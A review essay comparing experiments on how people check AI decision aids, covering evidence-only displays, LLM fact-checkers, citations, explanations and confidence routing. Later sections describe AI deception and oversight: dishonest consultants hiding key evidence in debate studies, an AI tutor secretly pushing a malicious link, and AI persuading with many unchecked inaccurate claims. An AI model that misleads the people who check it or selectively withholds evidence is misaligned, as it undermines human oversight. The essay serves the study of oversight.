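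People who saw a verdict, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the practice puzzles and the later ones. Thresholds did not change among people who had no AI or saw only the evidence. All groups became more sensitive with practice, and the evidence-only group improved most, so a longer experiment might have found a benefit that did not appear in 20 puzzles. People took longer with evidence alone, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for a verdict alone.

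Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were more sensitive, but their thresholds were no different. This finding is weaker than the conclusion, because testing whether knowledge protects people would require comparing how far a recommendation moved the thresholds of those who knew a lot and those who knew little.

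None of this gives a catch rate, because the signal people are detecting is a theme, not an error by the AI. A person who says "present" more readily will catch fewer of the AI's errors when it reports a theme that is absent, and more when it misses one that is present.

### Where is the ship going?

The remaining experiment does measure something close to the catch rate. Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, built a display for goal recognition, the task of working out someone's aim from their actions so far. Their 275 participants saw the track of a ship that might be fishing illegally. They estimated which of three ports it was heading for, then decided whether to send the Coast Guard. Each person judged six scenarios, and the AI was right in half of them.

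One group saw the AI's verdict with an explanation. A second group also saw the AI's probability for each destination. The third saw only the strongest piece of evidence for and against each destination, without a verdict. Participants could earn up to $3 extra for good performance.

When the AI is wrong, Alshehri and colleagues count every wrong human answer as over-reliance, so lower over-reliance means a higher catch rate. For the ship's destination, over-reliance was significantly lower with evidence alone than with either kind of recommendation, but under-reliance was significantly higher. This is the same trade-off as in the house-price experiment, which used a different task and model.

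The pattern didn't hold for the Coast Guard decision. Over-reliance there seemed to be lowest among people who saw the verdict and explanation without probabilities. Evidence alone seemed to reduce under-reliance, the opposite of its effect on the destination task. But these differences are too unclear to base an argument on, because Alshehri and colleagues describe a p-value of 0.02 as showing no significant difference in over-reliance, and one of 0.11 as marginally significant for under-reliance.

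On the destination task, people who saw a bare verdict with its explanation had better Brier scores than the evidence-only group in scenarios 1, 2 and 3, and worse scores in scenarios 4, 5 and 6. Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. They designed the first two scenarios to be simple and the others to be complex, and they suggest that people found the third easier than intended. The pattern could also depend on whether the AI was right, which it was in three of the six scenarios. If those were the first three, a verdict would have helped people there and hurt them in the rest, however hard the scenarios were. On that reading, evidence-only displays do better whenever the AI is wrong and are no better suited to complex problems.

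The group that saw probabilities further complicates Miller's case. People who saw only the evidence estimated the destination significantly better than that group in only one of six scenarios, and worse in none. A designer worried about a persuasive verdict could get much of the benefit of withholding it by showing the AI's uncertainty next to it, although evidence alone still led to less over-reliance.

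People who saw only the evidence were also quick, while those who saw the verdict with probabilities took about 15% longer. Alshehri and colleagues suspect that participants didn't weigh all three destinations and used the evidence to confirm what they already thought. If so, the evidence display helped despite how people used it. Participants found the display less predictable than the recommendations, and they were more satisfied with the explanation that came with a bare verdict.

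### Claims that survive the comparison

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz | Benk and Miller | Alshehri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Price of a house | Income above the median | Theme in a set of words | Ship's destination; whether to send the Coast Guard |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3; 2 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| AI right | 50% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Evidence without a verdict | One price at a time, starting with low | On request, or all visible | Explored by the user | All visible |
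| Group without AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overall accuracy without the verdict | Slightly better | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better in some scenarios, worse in others |

Showing evidence without a verdict had an advantage only in the two experiments where the AI was wrong half the time. This is roughly what we would expect if hiding the verdict mainly makes people agree with the AI less. Bonus size doesn't explain the pattern in any obvious way, since the experiment with the largest bonus had the most disappointing result.

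The best-supported claim is that seeing a wrong verdict makes people miss correct answers they would otherwise have reached. The house-price and ship-destination results support it, as does *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which had a proper baseline. In that study, tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring, some with an AI's suggestions and some without. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without suggestions made significantly fewer errors. When shown only a verdict, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the public on about 76%. Jabbour and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy among clinicians who saw wrong scores. The Coast Guard decision is the exception, though not a clear one.

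Hiding the verdict probably also makes people miss some right answers. Labelling the evidence by option can limit that loss, as it did with the houses, but only one experiment shows this by comparing labelled with unlabelled evidence. No one has found a large improvement in overall accuracy. These four experiments should disappoint anyone who hoped evaluative AI would make people better decision-makers in general, but they are more encouraging for someone who mainly wants the AI's mistakes caught.

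The claim that makes Miller's design distinctive, that people do better when they choose what to examine, has the least support. Most of these experiments can't test it, because everyone without a verdict got the evidence in the same way. Le and colleagues have since designed a study closer to Miller's example. In its materials, *Domain 2*, participants diagnose skin lesions with two interfaces, one that gives a recommendation and one that gives evidence on request. They see eight images with each interface and divide 100 points among seven diagnoses. They also rate which interface they prefer and then discuss in an interview how they reached their answers. *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, the tutorial for the evidence version, warns that the tool sometimes finds wrong evidence or weighs evidence incorrectly. Participants also learn that they needn't look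 at every diagnosis.

With seven diagnoses, people have a real choice about where to look, and because everyone uses both interfaces, the results don't depend on differences in skill between groups. But the interfaces differ both in whether they show a verdict and in whether the user has to ask for evidence, so either could explain a difference in results. Kornowicz's study separates the two by including two groups that got evidence without a verdict, only one of which had to ask for it. The group that had to ask did worse, with an average score of 0.230 against 0.185 (lower is better).

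## Which parts of a language model's answer mislead the person checking it?

A language model that checks a fact can show a person its verdict, the web pages it found, useful passages from them, an argument from those passages to the verdict, and its confidence. The experiments on houses, incomes and ships mostly compared whole displays, so they provide little evidence about which part misleads people when the model is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different parts of one model's output to different people.

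The study's participants judged whether sentences were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers determined which sentences were accurate. A second AI, the checker, assessed the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and judged the sentence accurate or inaccurate. This judgment is the verdict that a display could show or withhold.

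The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the majority judgment of the rest. They used the share of runs that agreed as the checker's confidence. The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online were right 75.1% of the time on their own. But on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the runs agreed, the checker's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

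Jain and colleagues compared their displays on these 280 sentences. The test was hard because the checker was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. But as in the house-price and ship experiments, the AI's frequent errors favoured any display that made people agree with it less.

### Nine ways to show the same output

About 72 people used each display, and another group worked without help. There are only two possible answers, so the catch rate is people's accuracy when the checker is wrong.

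| Display | Accuracy when the checker was right | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotes and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgment alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Judgment and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotes, reasoning and judgment | 86% | About 45% |
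| Quotes, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two opposed sets of reasoning and judgments | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8% but is not itself a published figure. A ninth display, which showed reasoning and confidence but no judgment, followed the same pattern as quotes and reasoning.

Search results alone made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them, but the people given only search results spent the longest on each sentence. It seems more likely that they read a lot and found little they could use.

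Adding the quotes that the checker had selected raised people's overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, and no other display in the study raised it significantly. With the quotes, people did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. The checker had done the tedious work of finding the relevant passages, and people drew their own conclusions from them.

The reasoning helped people when the checker was right. When the checker was wrong, reasoning shown without a judgment did no clear harm, although the catch rate was slightly lower than with no help. However, readers may still be able to infer the judgment from the reasoning. In the researchers' sample output, the reasoning begins "Multiple sources confirm that strawberries are a source of Vitamin C."

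The judgment did the most harm when it came with reasoning. In the researchers' statistical model, showing quotes, reasoning and a judgment together cut the odds of catching an error by 54%. When a confidence figure was added to these, the reduction was 47%. A judgment with a confidence figure but no reasoning cut the odds by 30%, and the judgment alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. This fits Miller's complaint that explanations of a judgment mainly persuade. Results from Kornowicz and from Benk and Miller also hint that a judgment does less harm without an explanation.

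People should have taken the confidence figure as a warning, because on these sentences it was never much above 60%, and a coin toss would score 50%. Yet when the judgment was wrong, people still made the same mistake more often than they would have alone. The probabilities in the ship experiment may have worked better because they covered every destination, whereas people who see a single low percentage don't learn what else to consider.

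### Better judgment or easier agreement?

Signal detection theory separates the effect of the quotes from the effect of the judgment. The signal is a correct checker verdict, and every wrong answer counts as agreement with a wrong verdict or disagreement with a right one. This is approximate, because the researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as wrong.

| | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
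| No help | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and quotes | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Quotes, reasoning and judgment | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The quotes made people better at telling the checker's right verdicts from its wrong ones, even though they never saw those verdicts. Adding the checker's reasoning and judgment removed most of that improvement and made people much more inclined to agree with the checker.

Being quick to agree with the checker helps when it is usually right. If the rates in the first table held for other sentences, the display with reasoning and a judgment would beat the quotes once the checker's accuracy passed about 74%. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays worked better than quotes on sentences where the checker was more confident. But the checker alone did better on those sentences than people with any display, so the fuller displays had their advantage mostly where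 there was least reason to ask a person.

In a further experiment, participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised the catch rate of people working without help from 61.4% to 67.1%. But people who saw the model's reasoning and judgment still caught significantly fewer errors than people working alone for the same bonus, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

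### Explanations written to support an answer

Other experiments with language models also find that a written argument for an answer makes people miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last had a language model's explanation.

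| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the averages imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the whole article, 81% with three paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. They accepted nearly all the right answers when they had the explanation, compared with about 84% when they had the paragraphs. This is the usual trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance, though 40% is strikingly low. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would miss this and might well choose the explanation.

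One reason is that the instructions described the explanation as another AI's check on the answer, when the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer it was given. Sometimes it generated an explanation of why the answer was wrong anyway. A model with a neutral prompt might have misled people less. The explanation also made people trust the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

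In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people who had finished high school problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for the participants to solve, so that they had to judge the AI's answers mainly by what came with them. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

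| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The order of the results fits that conclusion, but each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The gap between 47% and 53% could easily be due to chance. People also accepted more right answers when they saw the full reasoning, while their acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed, so the reasoning may have been more informative than the paper concludes.

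The format of a model's reasoning can also affect how well people catch its mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems with reasoning in six formats, and planted a single mistake in some of the examples. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they found mistakes better in a plain sequence of steps. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which format helps them catch errors, and their trust is not much better. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed, and people who reported more trust tended to detect fewer errors.

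### Explanations beside the evidence

An explanation might be safer if readers can easily check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI's verdict, with its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both explanations quoted or summarised the documents. The AI was wrong on half the claims.

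| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

These differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the explanations did make people read less. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Still, 64% of all participants opened both every time, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The higher rate in this study is probably due in part to putting the evidence on the same screen.

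This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that people who could also see the quotes still followed wrong judgments, because the two studies used different baselines. Jain and colleagues compared each display with no help at all, while Warren and colleagues showed every participant a verdict. Warren and colleagues therefore tested whether an explanation adds to the harm of a verdict, and they could not measure the harm of the verdict itself. They also had no group without evidence, so their results can't show that the evidence is what protected people.

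Their participants also never had to say whether the claim was true. They could either use the AI's verdict or choose "do more research," so someone with a vague doubt could avoid a wrong verdict without finding the right answer. The experiment therefore measures over-reliance but not the catch rate. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who doubted a judgment could skip the sentence, but the instructions asked them to try not to.

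The content of the explanations may also matter. Several participants said they spotted errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. This is easy when the explanation quotes two short documents, and harder with a long report. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could still be very persuasive.

### Two answers instead of one

One of Jain and colleagues' displays showed two complete outputs from the checker, one giving reasons the sentence was accurate and the other giving reasons it was inaccurate. This is a short version of debate, a proposed method for overseeing advanced AI. Of their displays, it comes closest to giving evidence for and against each option, but people who saw it were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help. It didn't lower the catch rate, but it also didn't help people when the checker was right.

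The display that argued both sides was a weak test of the idea. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the checker to argue for both sides. People also had to choose between two confident conclusions, one for each side. Showing only the quotes gave them less to read and no conclusion.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter version. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers to each question, with a brief explanation of each. The questions covered logic puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The main comparison used 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low relative to other questions of the same type.

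| | People alone | People with the model's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's main answer right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's main answer wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The gain of 17.4 percentage points when the model was right was statistically significant, but the gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong was not. Xu and colleagues call the result over-reliance because participants still adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. But participants did no worse in those cases than people working alone, which is the test Jain and colleagues use. The questions were so hard that most people would have missed the answer anyway. Showing two suggestions seems to have done little harm on average here, but also little to help people catch errors.

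Suggestions did some harm that the average doesn't show. On 15 questions, most people working alone found the right answer, but most who saw two wrong suggestions did not. Many of these questions were tedious, and Xu and colleagues think people used a suggestion as a shortcut. Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier, such as by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. In some of the science and logic questions that people missed, the right answer was the model's second suggestion, and people may have fixated on the first. Miller's unranked shortlist could reduce that problem.

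Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller ones and ask people for help with those it was unsure of. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions on topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got every deception question in this comparison wrong. So a model can lead people away from an error by choosing what they look at, even if it doesn't recommend an answer.

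### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues wanted people to check only the sentences where the checker was less confident. They used the checker's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and people's majority vote on the other 280. Unlike the selective prediction tested on clinicians, this gives people no say when the checker is confident. Combining the verdicts this way raised accuracy from 87.7% for the checker alone to 89.3%.

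The researchers then showed the search results and quotes to another 264 people. Individually, these people were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Together, the majority votes and the checker's confident verdicts were right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences. Much of the gain came from combining several people's ratings, which a clinic with one doctor per patient could not do. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it might work less well on new ones.

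Routing by confidence also leaves many errors unreviewed. The checker made about 236 mistakes, and the published accuracies imply that only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were mistakes the checker made with confidence. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, the combined accuracy would have been about 93.5%.

In Xu and colleagues' wider set of questions, routing some questions to people hardly helped. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of 952 questions, and the best combination of model and people reached 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. There were 85 questions that a majority of people got right and the model got wrong, but only 9 of them were sent to people, who therefore had no chance to correct the other 76. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating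 its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the checkers got better

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at checking facts. The workers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones. The quotes no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the model's full output, including its judgment and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, significantly less often than people working alone.

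This makes sense if the full output pulls people's accuracy towards the checker's. The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so following it would lower people's scores more once they had improved. They scored 70.0%, almost the same as the 69.8% that less practised people had scored with the quotes, reasoning and judgment, so the display had cancelled most of the benefit of their practice.

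The repeat also makes it less certain how much of the 91.3% was due to the quotes. The 264 people who produced that figure could have taken part in earlier experiments, and the researchers compared them with people who had less practice. In the later experiment, where both groups were practised, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotes. Each sentence had fewer ratings, which would make majority votes less accurate, but that applied to both groups. The safest conclusion is that quotes help people who are still learning the task and don't make those who already do it well less accurate.

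### Sound evidence behind a wrong judgment

Jain and colleagues sorted their cases by whether the checker's final judgment was right, but they note as a limitation that a wrong judgment can rest on sound evidence. Suppose the sentence to check is "100 grams of strawberries contain twice the vitamin C an adult needs in a day." The checker finds one page that gives 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams and another that gives a daily requirement of 40 milligrams, but still judges the sentence accurate. Someone who reads the two quotes can divide the first figure by the second, get about one and a half, and catch the mistake, but a judgment of "accurate" at the top of the screen gives them a reason not to do so.

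The checker's mistake could also start with the evidence. If the checker had quoted an unreliable page that gave 80 milligrams per 100 grams, the sentence would look correct to anyone who relied on the quotes, whether or not they saw a judgment. Withholding the judgment protects people when the evidence is sound but the checker draws the wrong conclusion from it. The catch rate of 64.0% suggests that the quotes were often good enough to use, or at least that they rarely misled anyone. But the researchers did not grade the quotes, so their results don't show how many of the checker's mistakes began with bad evidence.

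## Can the evidence itself mislead?

One of the twelve houses in Le and colleagues' experiments sold for a high price, although every feature on the screen counted in favour of a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. In the smaller study, where people explained their choices, all 31 participants who could see the evidence for every price without a verdict chose medium for this house.

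The six features were accurate, and nobody had altered the weights the model had learned for them from about 1,500 other houses. Houses like this one usually sold for a medium price, but this one sold for a high price. Le and colleagues had started with 28 features and kept six, so the reason for the high price may have been among the 22 they left out. The evidence led people to answer medium, which was also the model's hidden verdict.

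A critic of evaluative AI can use this case to argue that hiding the verdict only makes the system's influence harder to notice, because the system still determines which facts appear and how much each one seems to count. A doctor who sees eight facts that all favour basal cell carcinoma may reach that diagnosis and believe it was their own idea. If the screen had displayed the diagnosis at the top, the doctor would at least have known what there was to disagree with.

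### False, selected, irrelevant or falsely balanced

Evidence can be false. Some clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of the three commercial scribes they audited recorded a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A decision aid that uses such a note could list "regular border on examination" as evidence against melanoma when nobody had looked at the lesion.

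Evidence can also mislead when it is quoted accurately but without the rest of what the source says. One claim in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The claim came from a text that said a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years.

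Unfair selection of evidence can be hard to prove. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers explanations that describe how a person's details would have to differ for a model to decide differently. There are often several, and a company might prefer one that doesn't mention gender. If the obvious rule, changing as few details as possible, selects an explanation that does mention it, the company can announce another reasonable-looking rule that ranks its preferred explanation first.

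Accurate evidence can still mislead if it is irrelevant. A textbook passage on how surgeons remove basal cell carcinomas has no bearing on whether a particular patient has one, but a reader who sees it under the heading "evidence for basal cell carcinoma" could think it supports the diagnosis.

The windmill claim also shows how a display can look balanced when the facts are not. The AI judged the claim false with only 31% certainty, and one group saw an explanation of that uncertainty. The explanation listed three findings, all from an article that debunked the claim. The first, which counted against the claim, was a headline denying that a professor had ever said such a thing. The other two were fragments, including the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" from the same headline, and the explanation treated both as agreeing with the claim.

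The misleading house is closest to selected evidence, although nobody chose its six features in order to mislead.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined how physicians respond to the passages a language model cites. They built CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, marked whether each cited passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

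Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. But the published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. They also imply that physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw CORA's answer and in 31 afterwards, so their catch rate fell from 52% to 34%.

What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on whether they thought any of its citations supported its answer.

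| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it when CORA's citations seemed irrelevant, but abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

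This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Every answer came with citations, so we don't know what these physicians would have done without them. They also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded may have rated vague passages as supportive. The second row of the table contains only 48 decisions. Following a well-supported answer was also usually sensible, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others.

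Chanda and colleagues also write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. The misleading house suggests otherwise. If a guideline correctly states that most lesions with certain features are carcinomas, a physician who counts it as support for carcinoma has read it correctly, even if this patient has melanoma, so better reading would not prevent the error.

In one respect, the study probably makes physicians look more careful than they would be at work, because they had to assess every passage before answering and the researchers had highlighted the sentences on the topic. A busy doctor might only glance at the list of sources.

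### Explanations that lean on ambiguous signs

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right on 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

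| Shown with the verdict | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. The written explanation still had the highest average gain, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, it would help more on average than the bare verdict if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

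The explanations rarely described signs that weren't there, but more often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation mentioned that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had no obvious reason to object. Hiding the word "melanoma" might not have helped much, since the mention of mismatched halves would still have suggested it. We can't tell from the experiment, because nobody saw an explanation without the verdict.

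In a companion experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition in each photograph from several dozen possibilities. Wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation they saw, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students did the same task and followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

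Even among the physicians, seeing the AI's suggestion before answering seemed to matter. Xu, Hu and colleagues measured the share of people who were never right when the AI was wrong. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, this share was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw the suggestion first than among those who answered first. That was the largest such increase across the four displays.

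### Consultants who hide the evidence that matters

None of these systems was trying to mislead anyone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in the role of the AI to test what happens when the source of the evidence wants a particular answer to win. A judge who had not read a science-fiction story chose between two answers to a question about it. A consultant who had read the story argued for one of the answers, which was correct half the time. The consultant could quote short extracts, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word.

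Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the judges' mistakes, about 25 in all, they found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the speakers in two-sided debates about the same kind of question, yet judges were right in 74% of the consultancies and 84% of the debates.

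GPT-4 was bad at this kind of deception in 2023. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Newer models are far more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and human experts could change strangers' opinions on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. The AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity.

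The researchers told the AI to persuade people by giving them information, so its messages would have looked to listeners much like a presentation of evidence. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt the speaker had made things up.

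These listeners were forming opinions on policy, not looking for errors, so the experiment has no catch rate. Its result is still a warning for designers of evidence displays. If the system returns nine points for carcinoma and two for melanoma, the length of the first list may persuade the doctor even if several of its points are wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later, but a doctor acts on a diagnosis long before then.

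### What quotations and links can fix

Verbatim quotations stop a model from misreporting its sources. They also make irrelevant evidence easier to spot, because the reader can compare the passage with the question. They don't help if the source is false, as with the examination that never took place, and they did little to protect the judges in Michael and colleagues' study from selective quotation. A short enough quotation can even reverse the meaning of its source, as the fragment of the windmill headline did.

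Links let readers see the evidence in context. Anyone who opened the windmill article could read the rest of the sentence and see that both points in favour of the claim came from an article against it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding sources to a model's answers made people less likely to accept wrong ones.

People may respond to the presence of a source rather than its contents. Warren and colleagues point to an experiment in which sources reduced over-reliance even though participants usually didn't open them. The researchers had vetted those sources for quality, which can't be assumed in a working system. Chanda and colleagues cite another study, in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust in a model's answers. Leaving out the names of sources also has risks. Warren and colleagues did this to avoid bias, and some of their participants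 then took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was respectable.

A link also can't lead to an article that the system never retrieved. It protects against missing context, but not against missing sources.

### Checking the evidence with a second system

A second AI can compare the evidence with the original record. Fox and colleagues tested this by taking accurate notes of medical consultations and making flawed copies, each with a fact added, altered or removed. AI judges then read the transcript and scored the notes. Guessing would put the flawed copy below the accurate one 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

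Fox and colleagues think this is because an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Detection improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones.

So a second system is a good defence against false evidence but a weak one against selective evidence. Here it also had a transcript that recorded everything the note should contain. Most decisions lack such a record. No record covers everything that bears on a diagnosis, for example. A model may also fail to detect a misleading selection. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models judging claims underuse the verdict their instructions provide for mixed or cherry-picked evidence. A designer could instead have the second system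 argue for the other answer, as in a debate.

### Evidence the person asks for

Miller's design prevents the system from choosing which diagnoses to discuss, but the system still selects the evidence it returns for each one. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could also ask questions, and careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage, but they had to question the person who was hiding it.

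*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) argues that a request should count as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of its $J$ requirements at random, such as the hours when a speaker is free, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement, the check has at least a $1/J$ chance of exposing this. With 20 requirements and a single conflict, one check finds it 5% of the time, and ten different checks find it half the time. Asking the AI to clarify its answer doesn't count, because a false claim might survive any number of clarifications.

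More checks also create more chances for human error. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, will get ten in a row right only 82% of the time, so they might reject a schedule that has no conflicts. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of mistake, but their simulations used a second language model in place of a person.

Random checks are a strong defence against selection because the AI can't predict what the person will look at. They require a complete list of things to check and a trustworthy record to check them against, which are available for a conference schedule but not for a skin lesion. A doctor could still use part of the method by deciding which areas of a lesion photograph to inspect before seeing what the system has highlighted.

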